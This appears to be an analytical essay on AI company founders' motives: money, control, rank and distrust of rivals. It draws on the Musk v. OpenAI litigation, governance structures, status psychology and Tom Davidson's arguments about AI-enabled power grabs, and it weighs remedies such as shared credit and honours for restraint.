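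The email of 20 September contains a clearer example of people trading control for money. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. They had not challenged Musk about control because they thought their own shares, 11% each under the proposed terms, were good enough. They changed their minds once they considered what controlling AGI might mean. The two men acted on different motives within a few weeks because they had begun to take the possibility of success more seriously. Founders who care little about control while their companies are small may care much more as they get closer to transformative AI.

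After the fundraising meeting, Brockman also wrote in his notes that success would show Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". This is one of the plainest expressions of rivalry, and the wish to beat a particular person resembles what Kilduff found among runners. But it is one line, written after months of conflict, and Brockman also had a practical reason to want the money.

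In late January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world to win a close race. If he meant this, he cared about more than rank. But he was writing to a donor whose support he wanted to keep, and in the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool".

### What the trial decided and how it shaped the evidence

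Musk sued in 2024, about a year and a half after he launched his own AI company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and asked the court to remove both from their jobs and undo OpenAI's conversion into a business. He also wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. None of that money would have gone to Musk, so wanting it for himself cannot explain the lawsuit. But winning would have badly damaged a competitor of xAI, so he could have sued to help his own business. A wish for rank or sincere anger about the charity could also explain the lawsuit.

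The two sides gave opposite accounts of the 2017 talks. Musk said the others had wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as many shares as possible. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had supported a for-profit company himself and was unhappy that OpenAI had succeeded without him. Altman testified that he thought Musk's later attacks were "jealousy".

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described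 the verdict as "essentially on a technicality". It did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or what anyone's motives were. Musk said he would appeal. Four weeks later, a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to Stempel's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The lawsuit revealed a lot, but its evidence is lopsided. One of Musk's claims was unjust enrichment, so his lawyers searched for signs that the defendants wanted money. OpenAI's lawyers had reason to look for signs that Musk wanted power or envied a competitor. Neither side gained much by showing that an opponent had sincerely feared what others might do with AI, even if that fear was an important motive.

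The lawyers also had Brockman's journal but apparently nothing as candid from Musk or Altman. Brockman may therefore seem more interested in money than the others because he wrote down his thoughts and a court made him hand them over. People also try out ideas in journals that they later reject. In one entry, Brockman wrote that Musk would be right to say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company, and that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. He testified that he had never made Musk any commitment about the company's structure, according to CNBC's report in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*.

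Musk and OpenAI both quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI published a longer extract, in which he asked how to turn the nonprofit into a company that would still be essentially philanthropic. But OpenAI summarised the talks by saying that Musk had demanded "absolute control", although he had written that his control would be temporary and that he should probably lose a vote if every other director opposed him. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish and redacted parts of them.

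The jury did not see a text message that Musk allegedly sent days before the trial, after Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. In it, Musk allegedly warned that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". If the message is genuine, Musk turned down a settlement and expected the trial to damage his rivals' reputations. OpenAI's lawyers tried to introduce it, but the judge excluded it because they had not raised it while Musk was testifying.

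### Votes with money and votes without it

Musk gave a similar reason for wanting a larger stake in Tesla, the carmaker he runs, which is also developing AI and humanoid robots. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could give him about $1 trillion in shares over ten years if the company met a series of targets, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. On an earnings call two weeks before the vote, Musk said his real concern was voting power, because he did not want to build a "robot army" if shareholders could then remove him. He added that shareholders should still be able to dismiss him if he went insane.

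Musk had already said on X in January 2024 that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes before making it a leader in AI and robotics. In 2017, he had called the same proportion his minimum for OpenAI's board. He made these demands more than six years apart and about different companies, so he probably didn't invent the reason in 2025 to justify the award. The demand is also more moderate than one for full control, because other shareholders could still outvote him.

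But Musk was also bargaining, and asking for influence sounds better than asking for a trillion dollars. He had said in 2024 that without those votes he would rather build AI and robots outside Tesla, which gave shareholders a reason to agree.

A better test of Musk's motives is whether he would have taken the votes without the money. He said in 2024 that he would accept a special class of Tesla shares with extra votes, but had heard that Delaware law didn't allow this once a company was public. The 2025 award consisted of ordinary shares, which carry both votes and value, so it would suit someone who wanted to control the company, raise money for Mars, or stay the richest person in the world.

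Anthropic's founders have separated votes from money much more clearly. According to an October 2026 Fortune report on Anthropic's filing to go public, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share, through a company of their own, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. Founders who give away ordinary shares usually lose votes, but these founders can give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, and keep the full 50.1%.

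Suppose a founder has $20 billion in shares. Giving away 80% would leave $4 billion, and the founder would lose 0.7 of a point on the logarithmic scale used earlier, where a tenfold rise in wealth adds one point. If wellbeing stops rising at a billion dollars, the gift wouldn't reduce it at all. The pledge therefore fits the satiation argument's premise about wealth but doesn't support its conclusion, because the founders have kept the control that would let them go on competing. Outsiders also cannot yet check how much of the pledge the founders will keep.

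Anthropic's founders have given up some control too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. Accepting the trust's role is partly like accepting a neutral body, although the trust supervises only Anthropic. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it. The founders' special vote ends once the number of founders in their holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

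Anthropic's structure is good evidence that money isn't the founders' main motive, provided they keep their pledge. It doesn't show whether they wanted control for its own sake or distrusted outside investors, because founders who feared that investors would neglect safety would also want to outvote them. It also doesn't rule out rank as a motive, because a founder who wants to come first needs to stay in charge until the race is over.

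### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This is almost exactly what a founder who wanted rank would refuse to do. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

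The promise makes sense for someone who mainly feared a reckless race, as Brockman said he did when he wrote to Musk that January. OpenAI also gave up very little by making it at the time. Its strongest competitor was Google, and the founders already worried that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. They could easily have concluded that Google's project was not value-aligned and so did not qualify for their help. Since OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified, the promise was unlikely to bind leaders who did not want to keep it.

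Anthropic makes the promise much harder to dismiss. Its founders explicitly emphasized safety, and by late 2026 it had some of the strongest models. Yet OpenAI has announced no agreement to assist it, and the two companies still compete for customers, staff and computing power, so the promise has had no visible effect.

The fact that OpenAI has kept competing is only weak evidence that its leaders want to be first. They may think Anthropic's values are wrong or AGI is too far away. They may also think OpenAI is ahead, in which case its promise to stop competing does not apply. In December 2024, OpenAI described itself as "the leading AI research lab". Investors and employees with billions of dollars at stake would also object if OpenAI stopped competing, whatever its leaders wanted. A more informative test would be for OpenAI to say in advance which companies would qualify and who would decide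 whether one was close enough to AGI.

### Calls to slow down and continued spending

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow down developing their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up. Altman also argued for pacing development and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed depended on coordination across the industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. Axios reported in December that Hassabis and Musk also supported the call.

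Such support is compatible with all four motives. A founder who distrusts rivals should want rules that restrain them. One who leads the race and wants to stay first should also welcome a rule that slows everyone equally. Even a founder who wants only money might gain from such rules. In the earlier all-pay auction example, two companies competing for a prize worth 100 spent 50 each on average and gained nothing. If an agreement capped spending at 10 each, both would spend 10 and win half the time, for an average gain of 40 each.

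Support for a freeze should be more informative when it comes from someone who is behind, because a freeze would leave them there. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stronger models than xAI, so if Musk cared about rank, he had more to lose from a freeze than their leaders did. But his conduct was at odds with supporting one. On 15 September, Fortune reported that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet.

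The details of a leader's policy proposals can also be evidence of motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called for legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A founder who wanted control above all should resist giving the government a veto. Fortune reported that Musk has suggested rival companies review one another's models before release, with the government as a last resort. That would leave founders with more control, although Musk may think that competitors understand the technology better than officials do. Supporters of such proposals sacrifice almost nothing until the proposals become law. Lobbying for a specific bill that would hurt one's own company would be much stronger evidence.

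In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) observed that spending on computing power was continuing and even intensifying despite the talk of a pause. He argued that any theory of AI company leaders' behaviour has to explain this spending, because computing power costs real money.

This is a reasonable test of whether leaders are slowing down, but it reveals little about why they are not. All four motives give them a reason to buy chips, and even leaders who sincerely want an agreement have a reason to buy them while nobody has signed one. In Gan's model of three companies, one company slowing down alone reduced the danger far less than an agreement among all three. Companies also order chips and build data centres years in advance, so much of the spending in autumn 2026 followed decisions made before Amodei's essay. They can use the same chips to serve customers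 even if a rule limits the training of new models. Most of the money comes from investors and customers, so the spending does not show how much of their own wealth the founders would give up to win.

### Whether each leader believes that he should win

Cowen thinks each AI leader sincerely believes that the world would be best off if his own company won. He considers it too cynical to say that they are only after money, since they already have plenty. In his view, they are selfish in that they want power, meaning a general ability to achieve their aims, but they see this as closely aligned with what is good for everyone. He thinks they sincerely worry about safety, and worry even more about somebody else winning.

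The satiation argument and Cowen both start from the fact that these leaders are already rich, but Cowen draws almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks they still want to win because they were never mainly competing for wealth. This does not especially alarm him. He sees ordinary competition and a lot of ego, at higher stakes than usual, and hopes the companies will roughly tie for first place. On his account, though, the leaders would not choose a tie, so competition would have to impose one.

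If Cowen is right, the question about a trusted rival becomes much harder to use. Leaders who believe that nobody else would do as well have no rival they fully trust. They would refuse to let anyone else win, just as someone who wanted rank would, but they would sincerely believe they were protecting the world. Ambition might also produce that belief, because people who badly want to win have an incentive to decide that their victory would be good for others, and they can say so without lying.

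Cowen based this account largely on an advance copy of *The AGI Chronicles*, a book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the race to build superintelligence. He reads it as mainly about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) summarised Roose's views from the book and interviews, and described three quite different people.

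VandeHei likens Amodei to his hero Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and helped start the American atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. VandeHei thinks Amodei wants to build powerful AI before "the reckless" do, but finds it unclear whether these are the Chinese or Altman, whom Amodei deeply distrusts. According to VandeHei, Altman wants to build the biggest company as fast as possible, but his purpose is a mystery, and former colleagues say he tells different people different things. Hassabis had expected AI to be developed in a laboratory, with scientists and world leaders governing the work. In VandeHei's account, he is now competing in a race he did not want and trying to recover his earlier glory.

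These descriptions fit Cowen's theory unevenly. Amodei is the best match, since distrust of rivals is central to VandeHei's account of him. VandeHei does not claim to know what Altman believes, so his summary does not support the idea that Altman is sincere. Hassabis seems to have wanted something like a neutral body, at least at first, which counts against control as his main motive. But regaining lost glory sounds more like a wish for status or rank. A single theory of how AI leaders behave may therefore be wrong about at least one of them. Cowen and VandeHei also do not independently confirm each other, because both rely on Roose.

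Reporting suggests that the feud between Anthropic and OpenAI has changed the course of AI. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reported that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without their intense rivalry. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) argued that the split had led to a race towards ever more powerful models. Both claims could be true whatever the motive behind the feud. Former colleagues who fell out may have good reasons to distrust each other and also badly want to beat each other.

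For this reason, Amodei's relations with Altman are especially weak evidence of whether he wants rank. His response to a competitor he did trust would be better evidence, particularly if that competitor was about to win.

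## Whether a wish to be first would lead to a seizure of power

A leader who wants to come first might do nothing worse than work long hours. It takes an argument with several steps to get from that wish to a seizure of power:

1. The leader wants first place in AI.
2. First place is close to indivisible, so the leader cannot share it and still have it.
3. Lawful competition may not secure it.
4. Domination, meaning power over rivals and governments that nobody granted, would secure it.
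5. So the leader has a reason to seize power.

The conclusion is fairly weak, since people can have a reason to do something and much better reasons not to. The argument also works only if "first place" means the same thing in every step. The phrase could mean having been the first to build transformative AI or staying ahead of everyone else.

A leader who wants to be first would gain nothing by seizing power after winning, because no rival could change who was first. Crippling rivals before anyone has won would help, but doing so on a large scale would probably require the technology that the companies are still trying to build. A wish to stay ahead would be a stronger motive for seizing power, because a company that leads today can fall behind next year.

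### Who has the motive and who has the means

The founders' emails, testimony and conduct do not establish that any particular leader wants first place above all. Whether first place can be shared depends on how the industry develops. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson gave several reasons to expect one company to pull ahead. An advanced model is expensive to develop but cheap to serve to one more customer, which tends to favour a monopoly, though Davidson did not claim that these economic pressures would necessarily leave only one developer. Governments might also merge projects to protect them from foreign spies. And once AI can do AI research, the first company to automate its research could turn a small lead into a large one, so that for perhaps a year nobody else would have a comparable system.

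A lawful lead may be hard to keep. Daniel Filan suggested in the AXRP interview that employees who change companies take ideas with them, which helps stop any one company from getting very far ahead. Davidson agreed that this narrows the gap between companies somewhat. This spread of ideas supports the premise about lawful competition, but it also makes domination less feasible, because a company would struggle to dominate rivals whose AI is almost as good as its own.

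The people with the strongest motive to seize power may therefore lack the means. In the worked gamble, challengers accepted risks that a secure leader would refuse, but a challenger does not have the best AI. A secure leader may have the means but has less to gain, because it is already first. The more worrying case is a company with a large lead that it expects to lose, for example because a rival is about to automate its own research.

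### Admiration and fear

The main objection to the argument is that if founders want status, taking power by force seems a hopeless way to get it, because people have to give status freely. Domination might keep a leader ahead, but it would not make anyone admire the leader.

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes prestige, which is freely conferred deference, from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. Prestige in this sense is the same as status, although many evolutionary psychologists use "status" for both. In the paper's theory, people evolved to copy whoever was most successful, and then to flatter those people to stay close enough to learn from them. People therefore freely confer deference in exchange for access to knowledge, and have no reason to confer it on a bully who has nothing to teach them.

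People who are feared can still gain influence. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, put 191 students into 36 groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and each member would get $5 if the group's ranking was good. Afterwards the students rated one another on dominance, with statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her", and on prestige, with statements about respect and admiration. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

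| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| How influential the other members thought the student was | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| How close the group's ranking came to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much the other members liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominant students influenced the decision about as much as prestigious ones did, but only the prestigious ones tended to be liked. The dominant students inspired only mild fear, since the average dominance rating was 2.3 out of 7 and nobody could punish anyone. Cheng and colleagues give Henry Ford II as an example with more at stake. After the Second World War, he built the Ford Motor Company into the world's second-largest industrial corporation. His employees described him as a terrorising dictator, and when people contradicted him, he reminded them that his name was on the building.

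Intimidation may not work for long among equals. *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, by Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, followed student project teams through a 16-week semester. At first, both dominance, or intimidation, and prestige raised a student's rank in the team, but over time only prestige did.

*Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, describes how followers can restrain bullies by withholding help, leaving or ganging up on them, and notes that many societies punish coercion. Zeng and colleagues think the evidence contradicts researchers who conclude that coercion plays little or no part in human status. They also point out that the same person can have both prestige and dominance, because admired people attract allies, wealth and official positions, which they can use to threaten others.

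Several of these checks work only if the bully needs other people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, observed that even a dictator cannot collect all the taxes or hold all the guns alone, so he has to care what many other people think. A leader whose AI could do such work would need much less cooperation. The finding that dominance stopped working in student teams may therefore not apply to such a leader.

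Even a leader who needed nobody's help could not force people to feel admiration. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, explain that esteem is a judgement about what someone is like, and people do not choose their judgements, so nobody can decide to think well of a person in return for money. People can choose whether to give someone attention, praise them in public or be seen with them, but doing so does little for that person's reputation if it looks insincere. They make this point about paid praise, and it applies at least as well to praise given under threat. Their later book, *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), describes how people nonetheless compete for esteem through their performance, publicity and presentation.

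Seizing power would probably make a leader feared rather than admired, which is a strong objection to the idea that a leader would do it to be admired. The objection is much weaker if the leader only wants to rank above everyone else, because fear can achieve that.

### When the objection fails

People who take power by force can still be admired. Napoleon Bonaparte took power in a coup in 1799, and many people admired him during his rule and long afterwards, mostly for his victories and his laws. A distinction from Brennan and Pettit helps explain this: someone who is kind only to impress people seems less kind once others realise it, but a pianist who plays to impress still plays well. A founder who seized power would probably lose a reputation for honesty, but could keep one for technical brilliance.

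The founder might keep both reputations if nobody found out. Esteem depends on how things look to other people, and Brennan and Pettit note that people can hide whatever would lower it. But secret power would bring no extra admiration, since nobody would know about it. Concealment makes more sense for someone who wants power for other reasons and does not want to lose the admiration they already have. The secret would also have to last, and Davidson told AXRP that a test invented years later could expose what a company had done.

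Some people want dominance itself. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) measured separately the desires to make others do what one wants, to be admired, and to take responsibility for a group. All three were strongly related to a general desire for power, but only the desire to lead predicted reaching a higher rank at work. The desire to dominate was associated with anger and verbal aggression, and the desire to be admired was associated with a fear of losing one's reputation and, to some extent, with giving more to charity.

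A leader's strong desire to dominate others could explain a seizure of power even without a wish to be first. People with that desire may be less likely to reach the top of an ordinary organisation. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (2023) reports that more cynical people had a stronger desire to dominate, but were less likely to emerge as leaders in virtual teams or to reach leadership positions in a sample of about 9,000 employees followed for up to ten years. This is limited reassurance about founders, because they do not need anyone to promote them. The cynics wanted power more to avoid being exploited than to exploit others, which resembles the distrust of rivals that several AI leaders have expressed.

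A leader whom a rival is about to overtake would lose less standing by being exposed, since some of the admiration would soon go to the rival anyway. But a founder in second place would still have a fortune, freedom and most of their reputation, and could lose all of these in a failed seizure of power. The prospect of being overtaken would therefore be a convincing reason to take that risk only for someone who cares about very little except being first.

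### A path of small steps

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that someone who already had a lot of power would more likely keep looking for ways to get more of it, in order to achieve more, than start with a plan to take over a country. They might realise only late in the process that they could seize power. By then they might also believe that the government was doing serious harm and that they could do better.

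Wiblin objected that business leaders in countries such as the United States no longer think of staging coups. Davidson replied that people tend not to consider things they could never get away with, so they might start to consider a coup if AI made one feasible. He counted about 400 attempted coups worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, of which more than 200 succeeded. Few took place in mature democracies, and the numbers do not show what the plotters wanted.

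A wish for rank could move a founder closer to seizing power, because a founder who wants to stay ahead has a reason to gather more computing power, political influence and control over the company. But a founder who was able to seize power would probably already be first, so the seizure itself would require some other motive or a fear of losing the lead.

Davidson uses Volkswagen as an example of how far people in an ordinary company can go. It fitted cars with software that made them meet pollution rules during official tests but not on the road. Many people must have cooperated in this, though it was plainly illegal. Wiblin guessed that it had happened gradually, but he did not know the details. The case shows that people can join in serious wrongdoing without wanting to dominate others, but cheating on a pollution test is far less extreme than overthrowing a government.

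Davidson also thinks that people who choose to seize power are unusually likely to be narcissistic, sadistic or psychopathic. Even if he is right, this does not show how many company leaders have those traits.

He told 80,000 Hours that he could not confidently put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States below 1%, though any percentage would be made up. On AXRP he gave a "very made up" figure of 10% for an AI-enabled coup there. He thought it quite likely that chief executives would want somewhat more power, but less likely that one would decide to do something egregious, and he thought an attempt might fail. To illustrate, he gave two uncertain steps a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether his 10% was too low, because a head of state could also stage a coup. These figures cover every motive, so they don't show how much a wish to be first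 adds to the risk.

Davidson's main reason for optimism is that many people now share power and can foresee the danger. Most employees of an AI company would not want a few colleagues to control it, and most of society would not want one company to control everyone else. They can insist on safeguards while they still have the power, and he thinks it more likely than not that they will succeed.

### Racing, entrenching control and seizing power

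A wish to be first could lead to three sorts of conduct that outsiders might fear, and it does not make them equally likely.

| Conduct | What it offers someone who wants to be first | What it mainly puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Racing recklessly | A better chance of winning | Other people's safety, and the leader's own if there is a disaster |
| Entrenching control lawfully | Protection from dismissal before the race is over | Some money and some investors' goodwill |
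| Seizing power illegally | A way to stop rivals from catching up | Freedom, fortune and reputation |

Reckless racing has the closest connection to rank. It directly raises the chance of coming first, it is often legal, and the winner may be widely admired. The evidence for this connection is also the strongest. Race models, records of fighter pilots and studies of scientists all suggest that people take more risks or shortcuts when they care about being ahead.

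The wish to be first is less closely connected with lawful entrenchment. A founder who wants to win has to stay in charge long enough to do it, but may also have to give up some control to raise the money to compete. Davidson gave Elon Musk as an example of a leader seeking more influence, telling AXRP that Musk was altering the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok to make it promote political views he liked. If so, Musk was trying to influence opinion, which a person could do without caring about rank.

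A wish for rank gives less reason to expect an illegal seizure of power than to expect reckless racing or entrenched control. The experiments on rivalry found more cheating and sabotage, but on a very small scale, and most people who want to win a contest do not want to abolish it. The indirect effect is probably more important. Reckless racing could produce very powerful AI before anyone has built adequate safeguards, and entrenched control removes the people who could refuse an order. A founder might get into that position only to win, and then the founder or a successor might find other uses for it.

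### Remedies that address rank

Making leaders richer would not weaken their wish to be first. If every founder received another $10 billion, the one in second place would still be second. Founders could spend the money on more computing power for the race, and a larger fortune would make it easier to survive a failed gamble. A remedy has to change what people get credit for, or reduce how much depends on coming first.

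Founders could share the credit. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay containing the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had been working on for about twenty years. Darwin's friends arranged a joint presentation of the two men's work, and Darwin and Wallace stayed on good terms. According to Brennan and Pettit, two academics who work together can each gain from the other's reputation without taking anything away from it, which is one reason sharing can work. But they also argue that people judge one another by comparison, and the students in Anderson and Hildreth's experiment gained little from high status when everyone else in the group had it too. Shared credit may therefore appeal more to founders who compare themselves with the great scientists of the past than to those who compare themselves with each other. Contests in different fields would also let more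 people come first, as long as one company could not win them all.

Rewards for second place can backfire. Suppose three equally strong companies compete in the all-pay auction described earlier, and all follow the same strategy.

| Value of first, second and third place | Average total spending | Average gain per company |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 and 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 100, 40 and 0 | 140 | 0 |
| 100, 40 and 40 | 60 | 40 |

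Rewarding only second place makes the contest fiercer, because the companies then also compete to avoid coming last. The contest becomes less fierce if every loser gets the reward, since the companies are then competing only for the extra 60 that first place brings. An agreement to share the benefits of transformative AI would therefore do more good if it covered all the companies rather than only the runner-up. For founders who want rank, the reward would also have to include recognition.

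Science offers some evidence that this could help. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's research lost less from coming second than they feared, so accurate information about those losses might make some races less intense even without a new reward. Some journals also give teams that come second a chance to publish. In 2018, for example, *PLOS Biology* began to consider papers submitted within six months of a competitor's publication. But an AI company in second place might fear much more than a loss of credit, especially if it expected the winner to dominate everyone else.

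A joint project would end the race between the companies that joined, but people could still fight over who was in charge, as OpenAI's founders did in 2017. It could also make a seizure of power easier by putting the best AI in one place. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the present situation, in which he sees few effective checks on company leaders. He thought several separate projects under strict regulation would probably be safer still. Two companies that train their AI independently can inspect each other's systems, so one dishonest leader would find it harder to corrupt both. Companies could get some of the benefits of a merger by sharing safety research, without putting the best AI in one place.

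Honours for restraint would use the wish for admiration instead of trying to reduce it. Brennan and Pettit suggest that widely accepted standards, such as conscientiousness in public life, can direct people's desire for esteem towards the common good. Dog owners who clean up after their dogs stand out when few others do, but once nearly everyone does, the few who do not attract contempt. Praise might similarly encourage one AI company to be the first to delay a dangerous model, and fear of disgrace might later lead the others to do the same. In Willer's experiment, people gave more to a group after learning that its members admired them, which is some evidence that praise can work in this way, though the sums were small.

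Restraint may look less admirable if people think a leader is only after praise. Brennan and Pettit don't consider this a serious problem, because most people would prefer a vain person who does good to a modest person who does nothing. They suggest that Oskar Schindler may have saved his Jewish workers partly because he could not bear their low opinion of him, and that this motive would hardly make the rescue less admirable.

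A prize for the single most responsible company would give companies another first place to compete for, and chief executives who lost out on awards later made larger and apparently worse acquisitions. An honour for every company that met a fixed standard would avoid that contest. Companies could still earn it by only appearing responsible, so independent inspectors would have to check what they were doing.

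Restraint is also hard to see, because the harm it prevents never happens. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm, and he received international awards for it only about two decades later. An AI company that decides not to train a dangerous model will get no credit unless it can show outsiders what it gave up.
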